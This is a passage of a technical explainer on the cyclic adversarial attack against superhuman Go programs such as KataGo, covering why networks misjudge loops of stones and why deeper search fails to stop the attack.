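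The same objector had first taken the cyclic attack to be a fault of KataGo alone, pointing to the adversary's poor results against Leela Zero. Tony Wang replied that even 3.5% is far too high for such a weak player. Under the Elo formula,

rating gap = 400 · log₁₀(0.965 / 0.035) ≈ 576 points

so someone who won 3.5% of games against the world's top-ranked human, then rated 3828, would be rated around 3250 and belong among the best 250 players in the world. ELF is stronger than any human, so winning that often against it by ordinary play should take at least that much skill. Yet the adversary had lost to Wang. The objector withdrew the claim.

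Wang's argument rests on only five wins in 142 games, so the true win rate could be as low as just over 1%. The argument still holds because even that rate would imply a rating of about 3050, well above a weak professional's.

Human players judge a simple race to capture by counting liberties, without reading out the moves. Strong programs had seemed to know such rules too, but the episode led a commenter on the research team's summary to suspect that they only imitate this knowledge, well enough for nearly every game.

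People who defend the word "superhuman" usually say that it describes average play. The research team wrote that a program can surpass top professionals in common situations and do worse than an amateur in some others. Adam Gleave, who led the research, said in Scientific American's *Can AI Be Superhuman?* (2024) that the team had started to write "typically superhuman". Wu called strong Go programs superhuman on average but not in the worst cases.

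A match in July 2026 supports the claim about average play. Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat KataGo two games to one, but he started each game with two handicap stones, worth about 18 points (*Humans strike back*, The Korea Times, 2026). He chose that handicap because humans "simply cannot beat AI in an even game", according to Son's report on the first game, *World No. 1 Go player Shin Jin-seo falls to KataGo* (2026). Even after winning, Shin was not confident that he could do it consistently. Pelrine, a much weaker player, had beaten a version of KataGo while giving it nine stones.

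Shin did not use the cyclic attack. Nate Morse, an American Go teacher whom Lantz interviewed in *go lives* (2026), says that the most obvious forms of it no longer work on KataGo, and that using it would have spoiled the match anyway. Morse finds such attacks rather pointless, because every player makes mistakes, including Shin, and hunting for them shows little about how well someone plays Go. But Morse also says that even a one-point error is almost severe at Shin's level, whereas KataGo's error lost it whole games, and Pelrine could cause that error almost every time he played.

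## Why does the network misjudge cyclic groups?

KataGo judges most large groups correctly, and it often judges a cyclic group correctly once someone edits the position to break the loop. Any explanation must therefore account for why a closed loop matters. In February 2023 David Wu, KataGo's developer, suggested that the network counts a loop's liberties more than once. He attributed this to how its layers pass information across the board and to the rarity of loops in its training games. Researchers have since looked for the error inside the network and built a Go program without the kind of layer Wu suspected.

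### Counting liberties around a loop

Wu, posting as polytope, set out the idea in a comment on *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*. KataGo's network is convolutional, and most of its layers combine only neighbouring points, so information moves through them one point at a time. Wu compares this to a game of telephone. Information about a liberty at one end of a long group takes many steps to reach the other end, and training tunes each step separately.

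A simple way to count liberties under these conditions is to pass subtotals along the connected stones. If a stone receives a subtotal of three from the east and touches one empty point itself, it passes four on to the west. Other subtotals travel in the opposite direction. The subtotals arriving at a stone from each side, plus its own liberties, add up to the group's total.

The method works when the group branches like a tree, because only one route connects any two stones. A loop has two routes between any two stones, so a subtotal of liberties can return to the stone where it started. Wu expects to see "messages circulate around a cycle endlessly accumulating more and more liberties".

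Take twelve connected stones, each touching one liberty that no other stone touches. The correct count is twelve, whether the stones form an open chain or a closed loop. Passing subtotals in both directions gives these results:

| Layers so far | Count at the sixth stone of the chain | Count at any stone of the loop |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 11 | 11 |
| 6 | 12 | 13 |
| 12 | 12 | 25 |
| 24 | 12 | 49 |

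In the chain, the count stops growing once information has arrived from both ends, but in the loop it grows by two with every layer. A group with 49 liberties would win almost any race to capture, so a program that relied on this count would have no reason to defend it.

To count correctly, the network would have to keep track of which stones a subtotal already includes. Another comment in the thread compares the failure to do this to a common programming mistake. A program that walks from stone to stone without listing the ones it has visited is shorter and needs less memory, but it only works when the connections between stones form a tree, and it fails when they form a loop.

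According to Wu, very small loops should cause the network no trouble. A few layers are enough to cover the whole ring of stones around a one-point eye, and such rings appear constantly in the training games.

Wu tested the idea by editing positions that KataGo misjudged. He kept the inner group surrounded but changed the surrounding stones so they no longer linked back to themselves, and the misjudgement went away. It made no difference whether most of the surrounding group's liberties lay outside it or were shared with the inner group. He was replying to the post's writer, who doubted that miscounting could fully explain the error because KataGo solves simpler problems with liberties inside a group. Wu was more than 70% confident that his account was broadly right, or at least that convolution and scarce data were the main reasons.

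The edits show that closing the loop matters, but they don't show what the network computes. A pure miscount fits badly with how late KataGo's evaluation changes. Ordinary code marks stones with one, two or three liberties in KataGo's inputs, which Wang and colleagues say helps with an older problem, in which Go programs sometimes misjudged very large groups that were about to be captured. The network therefore receives the correct number when a loop is down to its last three liberties. Yet KataGo's estimate of its chances often collapses only one move before the capture.

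KataGo also misjudges some loops with one stone missing. A liberty count passed only between touching stones could not get all the way round such a loop. Wang and colleagues suspect that the network treats these groups as closed anyway. A human player would often do the same, since stones are effectively connected if the opponent cannot cut them at the gap. So if Wu is right that something grows as it goes round the loop, it may be a more general judgement of safety than a liberty count.

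### Looking inside the network

Wang and colleagues searched for the error in the network's activations, the intermediate numbers its layers compute. Each main layer of the 2022 network has 256 channels, and each channel holds one number for every point on the board.

Researchers compared pairs of almost identical positions. They built one pair by hand, took another from a game that a team member had played against KataGo, and adapted a third from one of the adversary's games. Within each pair, they changed the colour of one or two stones, or moved a stone by one intersection, to open or close the group's loop. The change did not affect the best move or whether any group lived or died, and it shifted the score by at most a point. Even so, many versions of KataGo evaluated the two positions very differently.

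At layer 26, two or three channels differed strongly across the entire board between the positions in a pair. Earlier layers showed nothing comparable. The difference was fainter in the third pair, where the group was safe with or without the loop. Wang and colleagues also made a control pair, in which the loop was broken both before and after the stone was moved, and the same channels showed no unusual difference.

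They also gave one position to two networks, the 2022 network and a later one trained on positions with loops. The same channels stood out. At this layer, training on loops had changed the activations in much the same way as opening the loop does in the 2022 network.

The error probably starts earlier than layer 26. Wang and colleagues compared nine versions of the network, two of which had trained on loops. All nine behaved alike up to about layer 11. After that, the most recent version began to diverge from the others, and the gap became large around layers 21 and 22. The channels at layer 26 may just be where the effect is easiest to see.

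These channels also change over the whole board, and their sign depends on whose turn it is. A count of one group's liberties would probably appear on or near that group's stones, so these channels may instead encode something computed from the miscount, such as an estimate of who is ahead.

The study compared activations but did not alter them, so it does not show that these channels cause the misjudgement. Testing this would require changing the channels' values and checking whether the evaluation recovers. Wang and colleagues suggest these channels as a place to try such interventions. In the 2023 forum thread, a researcher who had studied the internals of Leela Zero's network guessed that it would not be hard to get a rough idea of the cause. The researcher also mentioned a group that had made little progress on a problem related to liberty counting.

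### Replacing the convolutions

All the open-source programs known to be vulnerable to the attack use convolutional networks, and the closed-source ones probably do too. The research team first tried convolutional networks with larger neighbourhoods, which did not help. But the team had trained those networks on old KataGo games, from which the networks could have learned the mistake.

Tseng and colleagues ran a cleaner test with a vision transformer, a type of network developed for images. It divides the board into patches of two by two points. In every layer, each patch can draw information directly from any other, so information doesn't have to cross the board step by step. Training determines which patches matter to which. Wu had written that a transformer might or might not do better, and that he knew of nobody who had tried one in Go.

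The new network had the same inputs and kinds of output as KataGo's. It was trained only on games played by transformers. Tseng and colleagues began with 4 layers, then used 8 and then 16, and each larger network first trained on games played by the smaller ones. Training took 563 GPU-days.

The transformer learned more slowly than a convolutional network and played worse with the same computing power. But with a search of 32,768 visits per move, its estimated rating was 3863, just below the highest any human has reached. *Vision transformer*, a page on the project's website, describes three games against professionals, in which the transformer used 65,536 visits. It beat Yilun Yang and lost to Ryan Li after misplaying a complicated opening pattern that has troubled other Go programs. It then won a rematch in which Li agreed to avoid the pattern.

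The transformer misjudged loops too. The original cyclic adversary, which had trained only against KataGo, won 2.5% of its games when the transformer used 512 visits. That is close to its success rate against ELF OpenGo. Tseng and colleagues then trained the adversary against the transformer for another 409 GPU-days. After that, the adversary won 78% of games against the transformer at 65,536 visits, where they estimate that the transformer is superhuman. In these games, stones tend to fill the board, with only a small group inside the loop.

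The win rate needs some care in interpretation because the adversary had used 2,632 GPU-days, counting its earlier training, more than four times as many as the transformer. Still, the adversary wins by capturing loops rather than by playing better Go, which that much training might have made possible. Kellin Pelrine also beat the transformer by hand with the same kind of attack, when the transformer was using 65,536 visits.

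The transformer also fails on small boards, which is evidence against another possible objection, that 16 layers are too few to analyse a whole board. If they were too few, it should do better when there is less to analyse. Tseng and colleagues found that it still lost to the attack on 13 by 13 boards, about the smallest size on which the 2022 network loses. They also constructed a position with a loop on an 11 by 11 board, and the transformer misjudged it even with 512 visits. They don't rule out that a much deeper transformer, or some other design, would solve the problem.

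A small convolutional network trained from scratch with similar settings became about as strong as the 8-layer transformer. The adversary trained against the transformer also often beat this network, so it was not exploiting a weakness peculiar to transformers. However, the convolutional network became vulnerable to the original adversary at a lower playing strength than the transformer did. Convolution may therefore make the problem slightly worse, but transformers have it too.

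This rules out the strongest version of Wu's explanation, in which loops are hard because information has to move from neighbour to neighbour. A faulty counting method is still possible. A transformer can use information from a distant stone directly, but it still has to determine whether that stone belongs to the same group. One way is to follow connections from stone to stone, which requires a record of the stones already included to avoid counting any twice. Both kinds of network could learn the same shortcut if it works in nearly all their training games.

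### A mixture of both designs

*Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju et al., 2024) describes ResTNet, a network with seven convolutional blocks and three transformer blocks spaced among them. The paper compares it with a network of ten convolutional blocks. Both were trained on a million games between strong human players.

The test used 24 of the cyclic adversary's games against KataGo. Each network took over from positions with a loop already on the board and played 30 games from each. The attack succeeded in 70.4% of games against the plain network and 23.9% against the mixture. ResTNet lost between 0 and 15 of its 30 games, depending on the starting position.

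Ju and colleagues also had both networks forecast, from late positions in the same 24 games, who would own the stones of the loop. The plain network's average error was 2.58 and ResTNet's was 1.07, on a scale where a confident wrong forecast scores 4. But a good forecast did not guarantee a good defence, since recognising late in the game that a group is dead is easier than saving it in time. In three of the games the plain network's error was almost zero, yet it lost between 67% and 93% of its games from the matching starting positions.

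These figures don't show that adding transformer blocks cures the weakness. The adversary had trained to beat KataGo and had never trained against ResTNet. The pure transformer also did well against that adversary, losing only 2.5% of games, until Tseng and colleagues trained the adversary further. The two tests aren't directly comparable, because the pure transformer's games started from an empty board and used a fixed amount of search. Still, a drop in losses to an unadapted attacker is weak evidence of what an adapted one could do. ResTNet was also somewhat stronger in ordinary play, winning 60.9% of games against a set of early KataGo networks, compared with 53.6% for the plain network.

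The transformer blocks in ResTNet, a Go network, produce attention maps, which show how much weight one point gives to every other point. In one example, a map highlights exactly the white stones that survive to the end of the game, although they are scattered across the board. This suggests that the network can combine information about the safety of distant stones. However, Ju and colleagues chose a few maps as illustrations and did not test whether the network's judgement of loops depends on them.

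### The rarity of loops

If convolution is not the cause, the obvious alternative is the training method the programs share. Tseng and colleagues think self-play is a likely cause, though they allow that the problem could lie in deep learning more generally. They reached this conclusion by elimination and did not test it by training a strong program another way to see whether it had the same flaw.

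Large loops seldom matter in ordinary games. Wu estimates that one whose safety is in doubt occurs naturally in fewer than one game in a thousand. In top professional play, a notable case comes up only every few years, and Go commentators usually treat it as news.

Training does little to correct the network's errors on cyclic groups if few games contain them. Suppose that one game in a thousand has a cyclic group, and that the value head is 99% confident of the wrong result throughout that game. Its cross-entropy loss for that game is about 4.6, which adds only 0.0046 to the average over all games. A 50% estimate, by comparison, has a loss of 0.69. A better counting method would also take up some of the network's limited capacity, which may reduce the average loss more if used elsewhere.

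However, the rarity of loops alone doesn't explain the failure. KataGo's training included about 57 million games, so even if only one in two thousand had a loop, that would be more than 28,000 games. A human beginner can learn to defend a loop from far fewer examples. Rarity explains the failure only if the network already has a simpler method that works almost everywhere else, as Wu proposed.

Self-play could also make the few examples misleading. If both sides evaluate a loop as safe, its owner doesn't defend it and the opponent doesn't try to capture it. The loop then often survives, which adds another safe loop to the training data. The network's prediction that such loops are safe may be fairly accurate in games between two copies of KataGo but badly wrong against an opponent who attacks them.

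Tseng and colleagues found that both the transformer and the small convolutional network became vulnerable early in training and grew more vulnerable as self-play made them stronger, which fits this account. But the trend may also come from the unnecessary defensive moves that Pelrine noticed in an early KataGo network.

Ju and colleagues trained networks on human games, and the results suggest that self-play is not essential to the misjudgment. The plain network never played against itself during training, yet it lost most of its games from positions with loops. Human players know how to attack a loop, but their games seldom contain one. The lack of examples therefore seems to matter more than the source of the games, although a small network trained only to imitate people may also lose such positions for other reasons.

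Wu had more direct evidence that examples matter. In December 2022 he began starting a small fraction of KataGo's self-play games from positions with loops already on the board. This fraction grew to a few tenths of a percent, and within two months the network's evaluations of many such positions had changed dramatically. The network was still convolutional and still trained on self-play, so neither of these prevents a network from learning about at least some loops. Wu noted that some kinds of loop seemed harder to learn than others.

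## How much does extra search protect KataGo?

A handful of visits is enough for KataGo to stop the pass-adversary. The cyclic adversary, which exploits the network's tendency to misjudge loops, is harder to stop. More search lowers its win rate and reveals many of its traps, but Wang and colleagues found no practical amount of search that stops it. Unlimited visits would prevent every mistake, because KataGo would see every consequence of every move.

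### Win rates as the victim searches more

The pass-adversary, which gets KataGo to pass too early, stops working once KataGo has about 32 visits per move. Giving the adversary more search didn't help, even when KataGo had only eight visits.

The cyclic adversary copes much better with a searching victim. It played the 2022 network, without the patch against early passing, and used 600 visits per move itself:

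| Victim's visits per move | Games | Adversary's wins | Win rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no search) | 1,000 | 1,000 | 100% | 99.6–100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 973 | 97.3% | 96.1–98.2% |
| 1,000,000 | 50 | 41 | 82% | 69–91% |
| 10,000,000 | 50 | 36 | 72% | 57.5–84% |

The confidence interval is the range of true win rates that are reasonably compatible with the results. The intervals for one million and ten million visits overlap heavily, so these games don't establish that the last tenfold increase helped. The fall in the adversary's win rate between 4,096 and one million visits is too large to be chance. With a true win rate of 97.3%, the adversary would lose one or two games in 50, but it lost nine at one million visits. An appendix to the paper gives the win rate at ten million visits as 76.7% rather than 72%, which is also within the interval.

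Ten million visits take more than an hour per move, even on high-end consumer hardware. ELF OpenGo used less than a hundredth as many when it won all its games against top professionals. To finish the games in a reasonable time, Wang and colleagues ran the search on 10 parallel threads for a million visits and 1,024 threads for ten million. Parallel threads begin new visits before they have each other's results, so for the same number of visits, a search with more threads tends to play worse. The victim with ten million visits was therefore probably somewhat weaker than it would have been with fewer threads.

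Even with ten million visits, KataGo loses heavily when the attack succeeds. *Adversarial policies in Go* shows eight sample games at this setting. The adversary won six of them, by 89.5 to 167.5 points.

One way to judge the benefit of search is to compare it with what search does in ordinary play. Tseng and colleagues propose measuring how quickly a program's win rate against an attacker rises as it searches more, and comparing this with how quickly it rises against a copy of itself with a fixed amount of search. A rough version of this comparison is possible for the 2022 network. Under the Elo formula, the adversary's fall from 97.3% to 72% corresponds to

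400 · log₁₀(0.973 / 0.027) − 400 · log₁₀(0.72 / 0.28) ≈ 459 points

KataGo gained an average of about 41 points against the cyclic adversary for each of the 11 or so doublings between 4,096 and ten million visits. In ordinary play, the estimated gap of 834 points between 1,600 and 80,000 visits is about 148 points per doubling. That estimate is extrapolated from an older KataGo network, and the benefit of search in ordinary play may also shrink at millions of visits. But even the most favourable ends of the confidence intervals give KataGo only about 57 points per doubling against the cyclic adversary. Against the pass-adversary, going from 8 to 16 visits cut the attacker's win rate from 88% to 8%, a gain of more than 750 points for KataGo.

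Search also increased the compute needed to train the cyclic attack. Training a version that beat the 2022 network without search took about 164 GPU-days. Against the patched network with 4,096 visits, Wang and colleagues needed 750 GPU-days for a version that won 65% of games and 1,206 for one that won 94%. So 4,096 visits would have been a good defence against an attacker who stopped training early.

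### The adversary's own search

The adversary beats KataGo with less search. It uses 600 visits, about a seventh of KataGo's 4,096. When KataGo uses ten million visits, it searches more than 16,000 times as much as the adversary.

Wang and colleagues also kept the victim at 4,096 visits and varied the adversary's search. The adversary won most often with 128 to 600 visits. More than 600 visits didn't help and may have lowered its win rate. Predicting the victim's policy head more accurately didn't help either.

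They take this as a sign that the adversary's strategy doesn't benefit from looking further ahead. Another possible reason is that the adversary's search predicts the replies of a KataGo that doesn't search, so with more visits it would work out in greater detail how to beat an opponent it isn't playing.

Tseng and colleagues later tested whether adversaries trained against retrained networks were winning by searching more. Without any search, three of these adversaries still won between 13% and 29% of games against victims using 512 visits.

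### What a falling win rate can mean

The fall from 97.3% to 72% doesn't prove that search helps KataGo judge loops better. Wang and colleagues give three other possible reasons for it.

One explanation is that the adversary becomes worse at predicting its opponent. The more KataGo searches, the more often it departs from the replies the adversary expects. The adversary certainly lost some games this way. Against the victim with a million visits, it let five trapped loops escape for this reason. Winning those games would have raised its record from 41 out of 50 (82%) to 46 out of 50 (92%).

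Tests with earlier versions of the adversary support this. One version, which had trained only against victims with up to 256 visits, won less often as the victim searched more. But when it simulated the victim's search in full, it won all its games. Against a victim with 8,192 visits, a slightly later version tended to win more often as it simulated more of the victim's search, although not at every step. It played 48 games at each setting. The final version did so well against victims with up to 128 visits that simulating their search couldn't improve its results, and full simulation at much higher visit counts took too much compute to test.

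The adversary also trained only against victims using up to 131,072 visits per move, so a victim with 76 times as many may choose moves that rarely came up in training. Those moves could disrupt the attack even if the victim evaluated the loop no more accurately.

Finally, a victim that searches more may just build fewer loops, though the available games suggest that this is not the main reason that search helps. Wang and colleagues compare such a victim to a person who hates mushrooms and so is less likely to eat a poisonous one, even if they are bad at recognising them. But in all ten of the adversary's losses that Pelrine studied at 1,600 visits, KataGo had built a loop or come within one stone of it. In the nine games that the adversary lost at a million visits, KataGo had built a loop and the adversary had trapped it in at least five.

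### Sixteen deciding positions

To separate KataGo's judgement from these other effects, Wang and colleagues tested it on individual positions. Pelrine went through games that KataGo had lost with 1,600 visits per move. In each game, he looked for the last position that KataGo could still have won with perfect play from both sides.

He chose ten positions in which some moves clearly won and others clearly lost. He had to select them carefully because many positions also contain moves that only postpone the decision, such as a threat that the opponent has to answer but that changes nothing else. KataGo then searched each position with more visits, and the team recorded which move it ranked first.

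The team ran the same test on six positions in which the adversary could capture the loop three moves after KataGo's last chance to save the game.

| Visits | Ten positions: winning move first | Ten positions: postponing move first | Ten positions: losing move first | Six three-move traps: winning move first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,600 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| 5,000 | 2 | 1 | 7 | 0 |
| 50,000 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
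| 100,000 | 5 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 250,000 | 7 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| 500,000 | 8 | 1 | 1 | 5 |

This is better evidence that search improves KataGo's judgement. The adversary makes no moves in the test, so its poor predictions can't help KataGo. The loop is already on the board, so KataGo can't do well by avoiding loops. The zeros in the first row are weak evidence, because Pelrine picked positions where KataGo had gone wrong with 1,600 visits. But that selection doesn't explain why the number of correct choices continues to rise in the later rows.

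The improvement is not perfectly steady. In one of the ten positions, KataGo ranked a winning move first at 50,000 visits, a postponing move at 100,000 and a winning move again at 250,000. Searching this deeply also takes a lot of computation, although Wang and colleagues consider 500,000 visits feasible. If ten million visits take over an hour, 500,000 should take at least three minutes per move on the same hardware.

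KataGo solved none of the six three-move traps at 5,000 visits. It still missed one of them at 500,000 and at a million, and found the right move only at 2.5 million. A trap's difficulty therefore depends on more than its length. In a comment on *Beyond the Board*, the research team's summary of its later work, KataGo's developer says that search fixes a different blind spot, also two or three moves deep, more easily than it fixes the one involving cyclic groups.

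All 16 positions came from games played by an adversary that had trained against victims with at most 256 visits. An adversary that trains against deeper search could learn to set better traps.

### Traps that beat a deeper search

The final adversary had trained against much deeper search than the earlier one. To see whether its traps differed, Wang and colleagues compared 25 of its wins against KataGo at ten million visits with 25 of the earlier adversary's wins at 1,600 visits.

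For each game, the researchers counted the moves-to-capture, the number of moves between KataGo's last chance to save the game and the capture of its loop. They assumed the fastest possible capture, but included any delaying moves that KataGo had actually played. They replaced one game because it had an unusually complicated fight with three kos.

| Games | Mean moves-to-capture | Standard deviation |
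|---|---|---|
| Earlier adversary against 1,600 visits | 6.36 | 2.87 |
| Final adversary against 10 million visits | 8.36 | 2.69 |

If the true averages were equal, a difference at least this large would appear in about one comparison in 70 (p = 0.014). With only 25 games in each set, the true difference could be anywhere from about 0.4 to 3.6 moves. Six of the games at 1,600 visits had a delay of three moves, while no game at ten million visits had a delay below five. The team also thought the positions against the deeper search looked more complex, with more possible moves to consider. A longer delay puts the capture deeper in the search tree, where KataGo needs more visits to find it.

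The adversary and the victim's search both differed between the two sets, so the comparison can't fully separate what the adversary learned from the effect of selection. A victim with ten million visits probably avoids the shortest traps, so the adversary would win only with longer ones even if it had learned nothing new. Wang and colleagues argue that this effect can't be large, because the adversary still wins about three-quarters of its games.

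It could still account for a good part of the difference. Removing the six shortest delays from the first set, about a quarter of its games, would raise that set's mean from 6.36 to 7.42, closing roughly half the gap. However, the adversary's traps also became longer late in training, just as it began to win consistently against victims with more search. This supports the idea that the adversary adapted.

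Wang and colleagues then tested much deeper search on the final adversary's traps. They took five positions from randomly chosen games that the adversary had won against KataGo using a million visits. As before, each position was KataGo's last chance to win. KataGo searched each one with a billion visits and still chose a losing move in all five. *Adversarial policies in Go* gives the full games, which KataGo had lost by 97.5 to 189.5 points.

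A billion visits is around 100 times what programs typically use in tournaments against each other. At the speed given above for ten million visits, a single move would take more than four days.

Five positions are a small sample, and a billion visits could fail on as few as 48% of all such positions. These five are also harder than average in that a search of a million visits had already failed on each. But the adversary wins about four-fifths of its games against KataGo at a million visits, so such failures are common.

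KataGo solved 13 of the 16 older traps in the earlier test with 500,000 visits, but it solved none of these five with 2,000 times as many. Extra search is therefore much more useful against an attacker that trained on weaker victims than against one prepared for deep search.

Wang and colleagues conclude that search is a valid way to improve robustness but "will not produce fully robust agents on its own". They doubt that more search alone could remove the weakness without revolutionary progress in hardware. An attacker might also do better than the adversary's 72% win rate against a victim using ten million visits, because the adversary had never trained against a victim that searched so deeply and did not simulate the victim's search during those games.

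## Why does the search fail to see the capture coming?

One of the traps in the tests was only three moves deep, yet KataGo needed more than a million visits to avoid it. It lost five other groups even with a billion visits. Most of those visits end in positions where the loop is still on the board and the value head wrongly rates it as safe. The few lines of play that would expose the error get hardly any visits.

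### Averaging one mistake many times

KataGo's search values a move by averaging the network's estimates for the positions beneath it. Each estimate has three parts:

estimate = true value + shared error + individual error

The shared error is the same in every position beneath the move, while the individual errors vary independently with standard deviation σ. Averaging over N positions reduces the individual errors to about σ/√N but leaves the shared error unchanged.

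Suppose values run from 0 (certain loss) to 1 (certain win), and KataGo's position is lost, so the true value is 0. The network's estimates have a mean of 0.9 and a standard deviation of 0.2. After 10,000 visits, the standard deviation of their average is 0.2/√10,000 = 0.002, so the search estimates a 90% chance of winning with very little variation. A hundred times as many visits would reduce that standard deviation to 0.0002, but the estimate would still be too high by about 0.9.

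Real errors fall somewhere between fully shared and fully independent. If the errors of any two positions have a correlation of ρ, the standard deviation of the average is

σ · √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/N)

The search averages the network's evaluations of many positions, but averaging does not remove errors they share. Positions in one search tree tend to have correlated errors because they differ by only a few stones. When the search tries moves elsewhere on the board, the same loop of stones sits in every resulting position, and the network misjudges it each time. If each evaluation's error has a standard deviation of 0.2 and any two errors have a correlation of 0.25, the standard deviation of the average error never falls below 0.1, however many positions the search averages.

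A search that assumed best play on both sides, as chess programs traditionally did, would also return a wrong value if every estimate it compared were wrong, so averaging is not the cause of this failure.

An evaluator that is wrong by the same amount everywhere still picks the right move, as Boige, Boumaza and Scherrer point out in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Approximate Value Iteration in Self-Play* (2026). KataGo's error is harmful because it applies to some moves and not others. KataGo estimates its chance of winning at 99% whether it defends the loop or plays elsewhere. That estimate is about right if it defends, but if it plays elsewhere, it is losing. Because the search rates both moves equally, a minor difference on the other side of the board can decide between them.

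New information comes only from positions where the capture is visible because the stones are off the board or about to come off. One such position hardly changes the average, since a single 0 among 10,000 estimates of 0.9 lowers it by 0.00009. But the capturing move now has an excellent result for the opponent, so the selection formula makes later visits follow it more often, and the average above it begins to fall. The search therefore has to reach the capture at least once before it can start correcting itself.

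### A toy model of the visits required

A toy model gives a rough idea of how long that takes. In it, every move looks equally good until the capture is on the board, so the average values in the selection formula are all the same and only the bonus, c · P · √N / (1 + n), separates the moves. Each visit to a move lowers its bonus, so the search keeps the bonuses roughly level, and the visits spread out in proportion to the policy head's probabilities. The share of visits that follows a particular sequence is the product of the probabilities along it.

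Let the policy head give 0.1 to each attacking move and 0.5 to each of KataGo's replies. If the capture takes three attacks with two replies between them, the share is

0.1³ · 0.5² = 0.00025

or one visit in 4,000. With six attacks and five replies, it is one in 32 million. Every additional attack and reply multiplies the number by 20. These probabilities are invented, so the table also gives the result when each attacking move gets only 0.01.

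| Moves until capture | Attacks and replies | Visits per look, attacks at 0.1 | Visits per look, attacks at 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 and 1 | 200 | 20,000 |
| 5 | 3 and 2 | 4,000 | 4 million |
| 7 | 4 and 3 | 80,000 | 800 million |
| 9 | 5 and 4 | 1.6 million | 160 billion |
| 11 | 6 and 5 | 32 million | 32 trillion |

The visit counts in the first column are far too low for KataGo. In Wang and colleagues' tests, KataGo solved none of the six three-move traps at 5,000 visits and only two at 50,000. The second column is closer. To match the hardest of the six, the attacking moves would need probabilities of about 0.001. In the games the final adversary won against ten million visits, the capture came on average a little over eight moves after the last chance to prevent it, and at that depth the second column gives far more than a billion visits. This agreement is weak evidence, because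 the probabilities can be chosen to make the model fit. A proper check would use the policy head's actual probabilities in the test positions.

The simple model also leaves out the fact that KataGo marks down moves it has not tried, which delays their first visit. With Wu's constants, a move with a probability of 0.01 gets its first visit after about 500 visits to its parent position, rather than the 100 that the simple model predicts. Two other omitted factors make the capture easier to find. The network often evaluates the position as lost one move before the capture, which saves the last step, and several orders of moves may lead to the same capture.

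Finding the capture once is not enough to make the search avoid it. If the search finds that KataGo's most natural reply loses the loop, it next tries KataGo's other replies, which still have estimates near 99% because no line has refuted them yet. The search in effect treats the capture as the result of one bad reply. The value of the original move collapses only after the search has refuted every plausible reply at every turn. Three plausible replies at each of five turns make 3⁵ = 243 lines, many of which start with a lower probability than the main one. KataGo can also insert threats that the opponent has to answer, and each pushes the capture two moves deeper. In every line, the search has to find a good move for the attacker again at each turn.

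### Search traps

Ramanujan, Sabharwal and Selman described a similar weakness in chess long before the attacks on KataGo. In *On Adversarial Search Spaces and Sampling-Based Planning* (2010), they studied UCT, an early form of MCTS that has no policy head and adds a bonus only for rarely visited moves. With unlimited visits, UCT's averages converge on the correct values, because more and more visits go to each side's best moves. They examined how UCT behaves before its averages converge.

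A level-k search trap is a position in which the player who has just moved faces a forced loss k moves deep. Such traps are common in chess. Of 200 grandmaster games, roughly 12% had such a trap within a few moves of the position reached after 47 moves, counting both sides' moves. An exhaustive search to depth k + 1 always finds a level-k trap.

UCT recognised level-3 traps but usually missed deeper ones. On a scale from −1 to 1, a move into a trap should score −1. In one position with a level-5 trap, UCT gave the losing move −0.066 and its top-ranked move −0.056. The researchers then started UCT inside the trap, so that every visit passed through it, and let it examine ten times as many positions as an exhaustive search needed. For level 3, the estimate fell quickly to −1. For levels 5 and 7, it generally stayed above −0.15, although some runs found the level-7 trap. UCT searched too deeply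 in the wrong places. With a level-5 trap on the board, it spent nearly 70% of its time on positions more than five moves ahead.

Ramanujan and colleagues thought such traps very unlikely in Go, because territory all over the board decides the result and games do not end abruptly. This helped to explain why UCT did so well in Go and so badly in chess. The cyclic attack is an exception, because capturing a group of 50 stones settles the result almost as abruptly as checkmate, even though it does not end the game.

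The UCT experiments do not carry over to KataGo directly. UCT begins with no preference among moves, whereas KataGo's policy head usually picks out a strong tactical move at once, so the search may need only a few visits to find an ordinary trap. With cyclic groups, the policy head can hinder the search by giving the attacking moves low probabilities. Depth alone is therefore a poor guide to how hard a trap is to find, which also depends on the probabilities the policy head gives to the moves leading to it.

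### How bad can the selection rule get?

In *Bandit Algorithms for Tree Search*, first presented in 2007, Coquelin and Munos (2014) asked how long UCT could take in the worst case. Their example is a chain of D decisions for a single player. At each step the player either leaves the chain and collects a reward or continues. Leaving at once gives a reward of (D − 1)/D, each later exit gives 1/D less, and only the far end gives 1. Continuing towards the best result therefore looks worse than leaving until the last step.

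UCT takes extremely long to reach the end of the chain, because the bound on its visits is a tower of exponentials that grows with the chain's length. Its bonus for rarely visited moves comes from a theorem about independent samples from a fixed distribution, but the results beneath a position in a search tree depend on which moves the search has been choosing there. The bonus is therefore too small to guarantee that the search returns in reasonable time to a good branch whose early results were poor.

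Orseau and Munos (2024), in *Super-Exponential Regret for UCT, AlphaGo and Variants*, repaired an oversight in the original proofs and extended the argument to AlphaGo's selection rule, which KataGo also uses. The number of visits before the search first reaches the end of the chain is at least

2^(2^d), where d = D − 1 − 2 · log₂(cD), rounded down

Here c is the exploration constant times the policy head's probability. For a chain of 20 steps and c = 2, d is 8 and the bound is 2²⁵⁶, or about 10⁷⁷ visits. The paper gives 2²⁰⁴⁸ for this example, but its formula produces that number only with natural logarithms. Checking every branch of a binary tree of depth 20 would take about a million steps.

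KataGo uses the proof's selection rule but doesn't meet its other assumptions. The proof assumes one player, equal probability for both moves at every step, and a search that can revisit finished positions. The proof's steadily worsening rewards are also mostly missing, because KataGo already puts its opponent's chances below 1%, so a preparatory attacking move can't look much worse than any other. The measurements don't resemble the bound either, since half a million visits were enough for most of the older traps. *Understanding Sampling Style Adversarial Search Methods* (2012) argues more generally that such worst-case results do not explain why UCT succeeded in Go with a limited number of visits.

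That objection is reasonable for ordinary opponents, who rarely reach the worst cases, but it is weaker against an adversary trained to find them. The theorem at least shows that the selection rule alone does not guarantee a quick recovery from misleading early values.

### When looking further ahead makes play worse

More search could also make decisions worse. Nau (1980) proved in *Pathology on Game Trees* that this happens in an infinite class of artificial games. A program searches to a fixed depth, estimates the value of the positions there and assumes best play on both sides. If the errors in these estimates are independent and follow the same distribution, searching deeper without reaching the end of the game makes all the available moves increasingly likely to receive the same value, so the choice between them becomes more and more random.

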